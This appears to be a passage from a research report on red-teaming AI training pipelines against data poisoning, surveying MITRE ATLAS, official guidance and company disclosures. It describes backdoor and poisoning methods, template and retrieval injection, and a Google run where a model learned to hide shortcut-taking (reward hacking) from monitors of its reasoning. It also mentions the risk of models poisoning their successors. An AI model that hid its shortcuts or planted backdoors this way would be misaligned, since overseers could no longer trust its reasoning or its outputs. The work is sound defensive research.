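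The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at simple tasks, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. Given that instruction again, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples showed cheating and the rest were honest answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%.

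These experiments used two small language models and an image classifier, and didn't test pretraining. But they are a good reason for a pipeline red team to train its proxy model on the mixture the company plans to use. This costs more than testing a batch alone, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever the rest of the mixture changed.

### Can anyone detect hidden traits?

Banerjee and Aarne wrote that they knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning or inductive backdoors. Researchers have since made some progress on subliminal learning. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the instruction that would best explain a dataset. They start with a string of numbers in place of the instruction and adjust it until the model predicts the data well. Then they ask the model to put those numbers into words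 and keep the wording that predicts the data best.

In 20 trials with data from animal-loving teachers, 18 of the recovered instructions named the right animal. Seven standard methods of searching for prompts never found it. The test also worked on some datasets that had not passed the preference to a student, so a developer could get a warning about data that would do no harm under the current training settings. However, every example in these datasets came from the biased teacher. A developer with a few hundred bad examples among millions would have a much harder problem.

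Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the weights instead. They train copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher. Each dataset teaches different skills, but a hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. Their method finds the most consistent change and exaggerates it until the model starts mentioning the trait in unrelated conversations. It always finds some consistent change, whether or not there is a trait, so they call it a screening procedure. They tested it on animal preferences too.

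Neither method works against every kind of disguised poison. Draganov and colleagues found that their poisoned data got past every data-level defence they tried, and they recommended combining provenance with audits of whole datasets and of the trained model.

### Would an attacker choose poisoning?

An attacker who can already get into a company's systems may not need to poison its training data. Forethought argues that replacing a deployed model with a disloyal one could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack. The attacker could train the replacement privately, with no filters to get past, and it would never go through an alignment audit. Banerjee adds that swapping the model avoids every defence applied to the data. A company can guard against a swap by regularly comparing the fingerprint of the model it is running with that of the model it approved, which takes far less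 work than checking trillions of tokens.

This argument doesn't apply to outsiders. Someone who can only publish web pages or code can't replace a company's model, and poisoning may be their only way to change it. But Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning of pretraining data a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker can't control whether the poison survives filtering or has the intended effect. They also doubt that criminals who want money would bother, since ransomware and data theft pay better. Governments, which they consider the most likely attackers, have the patience and budget for an uncertain operation.

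Poisoning also forces the attacker to choose between reach and secrecy. Banerjee gives the example of a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in every American codebase. It could do enormous damage, but he thinks someone would quite plausibly notice it in testing before release. A backdoor that needs an obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects only code that contains the phrase. An attacker could extend its reach by inserting the phrase into codebases they had already broken into, though by then they might have simpler ways to do harm.

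In January 2026 Forethought judged that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. A study that Lamerton and Roger published four months later suggests otherwise, since their auditors found nothing until they knew whom the model favoured. The two don't flatly contradict each other, because Forethought is most worried about a model that pursues its hidden goal all the time, while Lamerton and Roger built one that acted on its loyalty only with users who already held extreme views. A loyalty that narrow is hard to find partly because the model so rarely acts on it, and it would be of limited use to someone trying to seize power.

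Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) says that AI red teaming should imitate real-world attacks on complete systems. By that standard, a company whose assistant obeys instructions hidden in any web page should fix that before it looks for poison in its training data, because an attacker can exploit the flaw without waiting for the next training run. But a complete system also includes its data sources, so a company that trains on strangers' code should test those sources too, even if other attacks are easier. Blocking the easier attacks would also make poisoning more attractive to the attackers who relied on them.

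### Sorting the alarms by source

Provenance records can make a mediocre filter much more useful. In the example with 10 million false alarms, suppose that all 250 poisoned documents came from five websites with 50 pages each. The filter would flag nearly every page on those sites, but on average only one page in 1,000 elsewhere. An engineer could sort the alarms by website and first check the sites where the filter had flagged more than half the pages. Some honest sites would also be on that list, because false alarms cluster too, but the list would be far shorter than 10 million documents. After finding one poisoned page, the engineer could quickly find the others on the same site.

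An attacker could respond by spreading the poison over 250 sites or hiding it on large ones such as GitHub, where the engineer would have to sort by account instead. Either would take more work than using five new websites.

Recording which model wrote each piece of synthetic data helps developers guard against subliminal learning. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to be especially careful with text from the model they are training, since a model picks up hidden traits most easily from its own outputs. Developers could also use these records to decide which datasets to compare when using the method of Egan and colleagues.

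Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to log every change to the data and, ideally, to save the state of the model at each training step along with the data just used to train it. They concede that saving all this would probably create major storage problems and that nobody has a solution that works at scale. They also say that many of their proposed security measures slow engineers down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

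### Tracing bad behaviour back to the data

Data attribution identifies which training examples caused a particular behaviour. It can find examples that look harmless, because it measures their effect on the model. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compares the change each example would make to a model's weights with the change that unsafe answers would make. The method processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. If processing time grew in proportion, 10 billion documents would take about 85,000 processor-hours, which a large developer could afford.

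Accuracy is a bigger limitation than cost. In a test of whether the method could separate insecure code from matched secure code, it scored the insecure example higher 86.5% of the time in one model and 60.4% in another. Guessing would give 50%. If a developer deleted the top-scoring 20% of its data, and the scores for secure and insecure examples followed bell curves of equal width, it would remove about three-quarters of the insecure examples with the first model and a third with the second. An attacker could make up for that by planting about four times as many examples in the first case and one and a half times as many in the second.

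Reddy and colleagues deleted 20% of a real fine-tuning dataset. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated jailbreaking method, and mostly kept or improved their other abilities. This is encouraging for anyone worried about losing good data to false alarms, at least in fine-tuning. But the researchers were looking for ordinary data that weakens a model's safety, which nobody had tried to hide.

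Attribution can be far more accurate once someone has seen the backdoor at work. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers poisoned 5% of 5,000 examples, then started from a prompt that triggered the backdoor. A method based on the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods like Reddy and colleagues' did poorly because the poisoned and clean examples were so similar. This kind of attribution helps investigate an attack after someone has noticed it, and it requires the defender to have kept the data.

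### Locking the data and running it back

Controls on who can change the data work best against insiders and intruders. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people for any change to a dataset, and regular checks of the dataset's digital fingerprints. These controls don't depend on recognising poison, so they work equally well against disguised and obvious examples. They don't protect against poison that was already in a document when the company collected it.

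Locked data makes another test possible. Banerjee suggests running the whole training set back through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour. With an ordinary backdoor, the poisoned documents contain the trigger, so the model might misbehave on reading them and reveal both the backdoor and its trigger phrase. Testers wouldn't have to guess among the 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. The data has to be locked because an attacker could otherwise delete the poison after training, and the test would miss it.

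Banerjee admits that the test would take a lot of computation. A model needs roughly a third as much computation to read text as to train on it, and writing a response to each document would add to that. Testers might also need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, although he thinks they could manage this because only a few kinds are truly dangerous. The test would probably miss inductive backdoors, whose triggers need not appear in the data. A company could start with its fine-tuning data, which is far smaller than its pretraining data.

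### Preparing before the danger arrives

Forethought is mainly worried about future AI systems, but it wants research to begin now because good defences take time to develop. Experiments can also show when dangerous attacks are becoming possible and which security measures companies need to start building early. For example, if experiments showed that defenders could succeed only with a complete record of the training data, a company would need a system for keeping that record well before the risk emerged.

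The case for starting early is stronger for record-keeping than for filtering. A company can buy a better filter later and run it on old data, provided it kept the data, but it can't go back and record who supplied a document or which model produced it. Models also produce a growing share of the data used to train later models, so gaps in today's records could make an attack hard to trace several model generations from now.

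## What do MITRE ATLAS and official guidance cover, and which attacks have happened?

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists training data poisoning as an attack that has already happened. But only two of its 18 real incidents involve corrupted training data, one from 2016 and one from 2020, and neither involved a backdoor in a language model. Official guidance in the US and EU tells organisations to protect their data, and EU law requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. Neither the guidance nor the law requires developers to attack their own training pipelines.

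### How ATLAS describes an attack

MITRE is a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. In the July 2026 data file for ATLAS, MITRE (2026) sorts attacks into 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims, such as getting into a system or staying there. The tactics contain techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. The file also lists 37 mitigations, or defences, and 68 case studies that each break an attack into steps and match each step to a technique.

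The case study on VirusTotal, a service where people submit suspicious files for security companies to examine, has four steps:

1. Someone obtained a tool that rewrites programs without changing what they are meant to do.
2. They used it to make many variants of one piece of ransomware.
3. They uploaded the variants to VirusTotal, which MITRE classes as a compromise of the data supply chain.
4. Several security vendors began to classify the files as ransomware, although most of them wouldn't run. MITRE classes this as training data poisoning.

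MITRE puts the last step under persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold, because poisoned data can go on affecting a model after the attacker has left.

The catalogue had 33 case studies in September 2025 and more than twice as many in July 2026. Many of the additions concern AI agents. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly.

### What the maturity labels mean

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a label for the strength of the evidence behind each technique:

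- **Feasible** means that the technique has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated** means that it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized** means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

By these definitions, the experimental attack that used 250 documents to plant a gibberish backdoor would only count as Feasible, because the researchers trained the models and added the poisoned documents themselves.

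MITRE marks training data poisoning as Realized and lists it as relevant to predictive, generative and agentic AI. The Realized label requires only one real incident of any kind, so it is not evidence that criminals have backdoored a commercial language model. MITRE also marks the publishing of poisoned AI artifacts as Realized. Among the narrower entries, those for poisoned models and agent tools are Realized, but the one for poisoned datasets is only Demonstrated.

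*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that users can filter techniques by maturity to decide which threats to prioritise. Testing only Realized techniques is reasonable for a team with little time, but it would leave out the purchase of expired domains, which is cheap and which researchers have shown to be practical. The maturity labels record whether an attack has happened and don't estimate how hard it would be against a particular pipeline.

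MITRE also divides its case studies into 50 exercises and 18 incidents, but an incident need not involve a malicious attacker. In one incident, a misconfigured server at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, let a security researcher reach the company's private code and, through it, 70,000 video samples. MITRE notes that someone with such access could have corrupted the company's models, though nobody is known to have done so.

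Companies sometimes describe the same case more dramatically than MITRE does. Trend Micro calls one case it contributed to ATLAS "a real-world data poisoning attack" on a model hosted in the cloud, but ATLAS lists it as an exercise. Trend Micro's researchers found more than 8,000 exposed registries, which store packaged software, and about 70% of them let outsiders make changes. An attacker could have replaced the AI models in some of these packages, but the case study doesn't report that anyone did. The case also involves tampering with finished models, not training data.

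### Which entries cover training data?

Four entries matter most to a pipeline red team.

| ATLAS entry | What the attacker does | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Adds, removes or changes data, alters labels, or manipulates feedback or data collection | Realized |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002) | Corrupts a public dataset, or the labels that an outside labelling service produces | Realized |
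| Acquire Infrastructure: Domains (AML.T0008.002) | Buys expired domains that a dataset still links to and replaces the content | Demonstrated |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets (AML.T0115.000) | Publishes a new poisoned dataset or an altered copy of a legitimate one | Demonstrated |

MITRE rewrote the main entry on 31 July 2026. An older version, *Poison Training Data*, remains in MITRE's separate catalogue of defences and mentions only changes to the data or its labels. The new version adds feedback and data collection, so it clearly covers the thumbs-up attack that Hillel and colleagues simulated. A company whose test plan follows the old wording might never have considered attacks through its rating buttons.

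The dataset entry in the last row is also new. It seems to replace MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* and adds that the attacker might alter annotations or metadata and might distribute the result through code repositories or file-sharing services.

The main entry doesn't mention the tasks and graders used in reinforcement learning, or text written by other models, though its wording is broad enough to include them. MITRE lists the technique of inserting a backdoor trigger only under predictive AI, even though most recent backdoor research concerns language models. The data supply chain entry includes a warning about labelling services, but none of the 18 incidents involves one. The incidents involving VirusTotal and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, support that entry's Realized label.

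Two more general entries describe how an attacker might win a developer's trust. In a "rug pull", they publish something legitimate, wait until people rely on it, and then release a malicious update. In "reputation inflation", they use an established account, with real downloads and a history of honest projects, to make a malicious dataset or model look safe. Approving a repository once therefore isn't enough for the coding assistant described earlier. The red team could get a clean test repository approved, change it, and see whether the next download is checked again.

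### Defences, and a new entry on red teaming

MITRE links the main poisoning entry to several mitigations, including the first three in this table. The other two also apply to training data.

| Mitigation | What MITRE recommends | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest | Let only approved users reach training data | Poison in public code or web pages |
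| Sanitize Training Data | Find and remove poison before training, and repeatedly if the model keeps learning | Poison that looks like ordinary text |
| Validate AI Model | Test for backdoor triggers, and watch for drift that might indicate tampering | A trigger that nobody tries |
| Verify AI Artifacts | Check the digital fingerprints of files | Data that was already poisoned when someone made the fingerprint |
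| Maintain AI Dataset Provenance | Record each dataset's source and every change to it | A malicious source with an accurate record |

These controls are sensible, but the entries are short. The entry on sanitising data, for example, advises removing poisoned data and then setting a policy against explicit or offensive language, which is a different problem. It also gives no way to measure how much poisoned data a filter misses.

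On 21 July 2026 MITRE added a mitigation that comes closer to pipeline red teaming. MITRE advises organisations to set up an AI red team that attacks the whole system, including its data, and to map the points where someone could interfere during training and use. The team should agree in advance on what it may touch and when it must stop, run destructive tests in isolation, and remove any modified data afterwards. It should then retest whatever the developers fix.

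A company could use this entry to justify most of the exercise described earlier, in which a red team plants files in a copy of the pipeline, but it would have to work out the details itself. The entry doesn't mention planting known bad items to test a filter, training a proxy model, or comparing the result with a clean model. It lists data as one of more than a dozen things to consider, so a red team could follow it and still spend all its time on prompts.

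So far, MITRE's ready-made tests also target finished systems. Cunningham and Dotter describe a project, whose members include Microsoft and JPMorganChase, to turn ATLAS techniques into attacks that defenders can run on their own systems. The only scenario they name is prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. MITRE plans to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, its tool for automating simulated attacks. Starting with prompt injection is understandable because a test takes minutes and works on any chatbot, whereas a poisoning scenario would need a dataset, a training run and a clean model for comparison.

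### What official guidance asks for

The table compares five other documents, which differ mainly in whether they recommend controls on data or require adversarial tests. The only binding requirement for such tests applies to the model.

| Document | Controls on training data | Adversarial tests | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications (2025) | Provenance, vetting of suppliers, dataset versions | Recommends red teaming for model robustness | No |
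| NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy (2025) | Data cleaning, robust training, fingerprints | Describes attacks and defences, but sets no test programme | No |
| *AI Data Security*, from the NSA, CISA and partners (2025) | Provenance, signatures, encryption, access limits | No programme for attacking the data | No |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Measures against poisoning in high-risk systems | Requires tests of the most capable general-purpose models | Yes |
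| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Checks for tampering | Covers models and the company's security | No, but companies can use it to show compliance |

OWASP is a nonprofit best known for its lists of common weaknesses in websites. In LLM04, its entry on data and model poisoning, it advises developers to track where data came from, vet their suppliers, and monitor training for signs of poisoning. It also recommends red team campaigns and "adversarial techniques", but its example is federated learning, which is a way of training a model across many computers without pooling their data, not a way of testing one. The entry therefore gives little help with how to run a test.

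NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is more useful for choosing which attacker to simulate. It distinguishes attackers who control the labels from those who can change only the data, and a red team could base its starting assumptions on such categories. It also discusses defences, including data cleaning, training methods less sensitive to poisoned data, and inspecting a model for backdoors.

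*AI Data Security* is the most practical of the US documents. The US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published it in May 2025 with the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It explains the expired-domain and Wikipedia attacks and recommends digital fingerprints for data downloaded from the web. It also suggests that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. A supplier that has never checked for poisoned data could truthfully certify this, because it doesn't know of any.

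Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly mentions data poisoning. It requires high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or credit scoring, to have measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. It doesn't require companies to try such an attack themselves, though a red team's results would be good evidence that the measures work.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to test their models adversarially and document the results. A provider could do this partly by training a proxy model on deliberately poisoned data, but it could also comply by testing the model only with prompts. The Act separately requires these providers to document where their training data came from and how they cleaned it.

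The code of practice's measures against insider threats include checking training data for signs of tampering. The code also calls for red teaming of the company's security. A company could combine the two by having someone tamper with a copy of the data to test whether the check works, though the code doesn't connect them.

The developer of the coding assistant might fall outside both articles, because a programming tool isn't normally a high-risk system and another company made the base model. The developer's customers who wanted a pipeline test would then have to ask for it in their contracts.

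### Poisoned training, poisoned search and infected files

People use "poisoning" for several attacks that need different defences. ATLAS also uses the word in separate entries for attacks on an agent's memory, its tools, and the data those tools return. Only some of the attacks called poisoning change what a model learns in training.

Poisoned search is the attack easiest to confuse with poisoned training. Many chatbots look up web pages or company documents before answering. In August 2024, researchers from the security company Zenity sent an email containing false bank details to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. When someone asked for a supplier's bank details, Copilot found the email and gave the attacker's account instead. The model's weights hadn't changed, so deleting the email would have ended the attack, whereas behaviour learned from poisoned training data can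 remain after the developer deletes the data.

Malware in a model file attacks the computer that loads the file, and it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. The security company ReversingLabs found real cases on Hugging Face, a large public library of models and datasets, where loading a model gave an attacker control of the computer. The attackers had put the malicious code first and damaged the files after it, so the code still ran but the site's scanner failed to read the rest. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner.

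An attacker can also take over a trusted name. When a Hugging Face user deletes an account, someone else may be able to register the name and upload a malicious model at the old address. Researchers at Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks, used this method to run code through model catalogues operated by Google and Microsoft. The attack resembles buying expired domains, but the victim downloads a malicious model rather than altered training data.

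A fourth kind of attack looks almost exactly like a learned backdoor. Language models usually come with a template, a small program that arranges the user's message before the model reads it. Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu altered the template so that it added hidden instructions when a trigger appeared. The attack worked on 18 models from seven families without changing their weights. An output red team that found this behaviour might reasonably suspect poisoned data, and the company could spend months searching its training set. The team could instead find the cause in minutes by running the same weights with a clean template.

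### Which attacks have happened?

The table grades the five best-known claims by whether anyone has shown that corrupted data changed a trained model.

| Case | What happened | Evidence that training changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Users taught a chatbot to post abuse | Good, though some posts were only repetition |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Someone flooded a malware database with variants | Moderate |
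| Pravda network | Pro-Russian websites published millions of articles | Weak, since web search could explain the results |
| Anti-AI activists | Activists offered faulty text and code to web crawlers | None published |
| DeepSeek R1 | Text on GitHub allegedly unlocked the model | Weak |

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The chatbot learned from its conversations, so users coordinated to send it racist and offensive messages, and it began posting similar ones to other people. Microsoft took it down within 24 hours and apologised. The attack and the harm are not in dispute, but how much Tay learned is less certain, because users also exploited a "repeat after me" command that made it post whatever they typed. Tay learned while it was running, so the attackers got results within hours, whereas someone who poisons web pages today may wait months for a model that might not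 be trained on them.

In the VirusTotal case, researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports about one ransomware family. The files all had the same compile time and shared 74% to 98% of their code. MITRE concludes that they poisoned the data used to train security companies' models. The wrong classifications support this, but MITRE doesn't name a model or report how much its accuracy changed. Nobody knows who uploaded the files or why. A check for near-duplicates would probably have caught files this similar.

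The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked to Pravda pages, which suggests that the chatbots were finding those pages through web search. The test couldn't show whether the answers without links came from search or training.

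*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) found a much smaller problem. Four chatbots repeated false claims in 5% of answers and cited Pravda sites in 8%, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different questions, and NewsGuard chose claims that the network was spreading. Neither study shows that the articles influenced a model through its training data. A researcher could test that by asking the same questions with search turned off and comparing models trained before and after the articles appeared.

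Poison Fountain, an activist project that became public in January 2026, openly asks website owners to pass faulty material to AI companies' crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* showed that public filters can miss most of this kind of material, but nobody has published evidence that a company trained on it or that a model became worse because of it. Any damage would be hard to notice, since even a large campaign is small compared with the whole web.

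ATLAS contains no incident in which someone secretly backdoored a language model through its training data. This offers limited reassurance, because a successful attacker would want to keep the backdoor quiet, and auditors in several experiments missed backdoors that researchers had planted. In the clearest public example of stray text changing a commercial language model, Anthropic's own published transcripts accidentally taught an early version of Claude Opus 4 about an invented chicken company.

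If true, the claim about DeepSeek R1 would be the closest thing to such an incident. In early 2025, 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays people to find flaws in AI systems, publicised the claim, which concerned jailbreak text that someone had posted on GitHub months earlier. The text had supposedly entered the model's training data, so that a short phrase was enough to remove its refusals. DeepSeek hasn't published that data, so outsiders can't check whether it included the text. The phrase might also have worked because the chatbot looked the text up online, or because the model was easy to jailbreak anyway.

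DeepSeek published R1's weights, so this claim is easier to test than most. A researcher could run the model offline, send it a few hundred harmful requests with the phrase and with similar phrases, and repeat the test on a model trained before the text appeared. If only R1 complied, and only when a request included the exact phrase, that would be strong evidence that it learned a backdoor in training, even without access to the data.

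## What have AI companies disclosed about testing their own data?

AI companies have published research on data poisoning, brief descriptions of how they filter their data, and a few accounts of training that went wrong. They have disclosed much less about whether anyone has tested their pipelines by trying to poison them. None of the disclosures below reports the results of such a test, although the companies may have run some privately or reported them elsewhere. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Some of these evaluators can see training data, but nobody has announced a plan for them to plant bad data and count how much gets through.

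### Research, descriptions, results and faults

Anthropic and Microsoft have published research on poisoning, which shows that they take the danger seriously but not how well their own filters would stop a real attacker. Anthropic helped write the study in which 250 documents planted a backdoor that made models output gibberish. Microsoft's researchers have published a scanner for backdoored models and attacks on coding agents.

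Descriptions of data controls show customers what a company tries to do. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, the company removed duplicates and filtered the training data for safety and quality. The card doesn't show how many poisoned files would pass, or whether Google has measured this. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which scores the company's openness, gives it a point for naming its web crawlers and explaining how websites can opt out. That information helps publishers keep their content out of the training data, but it doesn't help customers who worry that a publisher might deliberately put poisoned content in.

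The result of a test with planted poisoned data would be far more useful, because it would show how much of that data got through and what a model learned from it. Anthropic's review of training data for Mythos 5.1 comes fairly close, but people who search real data for problems can't know how many they missed. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI uses its strongest models to attack the isolated environments where it trains new ones. This tests whether a model can escape but doesn't test whether bad data can get in.

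Companies also sometimes report training faults. Anthropic's account of the invented chicken company is one example, and Google published another in October 2026. These reports show what a mistake did after the usual checks missed it. Planned tests on a replica can only imitate this. But a company can report only the faults it notices and chooses which of those to publish, so one with no reported faults may have looked less carefully.

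### What six companies have made public

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on outside testing for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. No heading in its chapters on misuse and safeguards mentions poisoned training data. Headings are weak evidence, since a poisoning test could appear under a general one such as "Model Training", but a customer couldn't tell from them where to look for such a test.

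METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments. The table combines this list with the companies' own disclosures. "Not examined" means the comparison doesn't cover that point, though the company may well have published something about it.

| Company | Data sources and filtering | Insider access and labelling vendors | Poisoning tests | Outside review |
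|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reviews training data for problems; marks the experimental transcripts it releases | Finds workers through outside platforms for tasks including preference selection | Research on experimental models | METR has employee-like access |
| OpenAI | Summary of the data behind GPT-6 Astra | Not examined | Not examined | Four organisations have agreed to work inside the company |
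| Google | Names of crawlers, opt-out rules, general types of filter | Not examined | No heading on poisoning in the chapters on misuse and safeguards | Outside tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Meta | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Past trial assessment with METR |
| Microsoft | Not examined | Not examined | Research on experimental models | Not examined |
| Amazon | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Past trial assessment with METR |

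The table doesn't show whether Forethought was right to suspect that leading companies audit their trained models but keep no tamper-proof record of the training data.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest why companies might pay less attention to tampering than to other security problems. An outage immediately loses a company money and customers, so companies already work hard to prevent one. The RAND Corporation has published a detailed framework of threats and defences for theft of a model's weights. Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for tampering, with defined levels of security and concrete advice, and they want NIST to write voluntary guidance. Without such guidance, companies have no standard way to report their results, and customers would struggle to compare the companies that reported them.

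### How Google's penalty hid the shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to this written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work.

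*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. By the end, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions had risen by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them had grown from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks at the start, and the 26% increase in signs meant 26% more shortcuts.

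| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone reading the model's reasoning would find slightly fewer shortcuts than before, although the model was taking more and hiding four times as many. Counting only suspicious words would be even more misleading, because their 61% fall would suggest that the model was now taking about 39 shortcuts, less than a third of the real number. Suspicious words fell much more than mentioned shortcuts did, perhaps because the model also used milder language for the shortcuts it mentioned.

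This happens because reinforcement learning favors attempts that score higher. If two attempts take the same shortcut and only one mentions it, the penalty lowers that attempt's score, so training makes the other more likely. The model could also avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut, but it would then lose the reward the shortcut earns.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a full-size model. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

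The fault in this run was what the penalty applied to. Nobody had poisoned the run, and a data filter would have found no bad document to remove. The same fault could also make other tests less reliable. Syros and colleagues built backdoored coding models that mentioned their trigger in their reasoning, but a penalty like Google's could have taught the models not to mention it.

A pipeline red team could look for this fault before training starts. It would give the grader pairs of responses with identical solutions that take a shortcut, where the reasoning admits the shortcut in only one, and check whether the scores differ. The test would take minutes and wouldn't require training a model.

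### Outside evaluators move in

Outside evaluators used to see mainly the model itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that evaluators of GPT-5 received early checkpoints, some of the company's own test results and versions with fewer safeguards. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, and says the problem arose much earlier in development. It also warns that a misaligned model used inside a company might try to poison its successor.

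In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company take in outside evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes his pledge that the evaluators should help assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes". The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

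OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the programme's terms for three of the evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The fourth, Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

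| Evaluator | What it will assess | Training material in scope |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Training pipelines, according to Amodei's pledge |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | "Relevant training data", checkpoints, and records of interventions in training |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The model's attempts at tasks, checkpoints and monitoring records from that run |
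| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Transcripts from earlier training runs |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor training and find faults | No datasets named |

### Could they find poisoned data?

Training data is partly in scope, and Apollo Research has the clearest access to it. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, where one of their questions is whether training encourages models to subvert human control. Whether an outsider could have added something to the data is a separate question. For example, a code file with a planted security flaw wouldn't reward a model for evading oversight, so an evaluator could correctly conclude that training hadn't encouraged subversion even though the file was still in the data.

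The evaluators are also mainly interested in the later stages of training. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post from Apollo Research, calls for third parties to examine fine-tuning datasets, reward signals, training tasks and how the developer responded to warning signs. Such a review could find a corrupted grader or a suspicious set of demonstrations, but it wouldn't cover the web text used in pretraining, where most outside attackers have their best chance of planting malicious data.

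METR's access at OpenAI is better suited to finding a fault like Google's. An evaluator who has the model's attempts at tasks from different points in training can compare what the model did with what it wrote, and see whether the two diverge as training goes on. Someone with only the final model would have no earlier version to compare it with.

None of the announced assessments involves planting bad data, but both companies have accepted similar tests of another safeguard. METR lists a red team exercise on Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and OpenAI says it recently worked with METR to stress-test its monitors and has preliminarily agreed to another such assessment. A data filter could be tested the same way, though testing what a model learns from the files that pass the filter would take longer and cost more.

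### What the evaluators can't do

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticises the narrow scope of OpenAI's programme. She says only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These limits could matter a lot for training data, because an engineer who notices a strange batch of files may mention it to a colleague long before anyone writes a report.

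OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Evaluators can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. They can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, so a poisoned model caught before release might never appear in their public report. But Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

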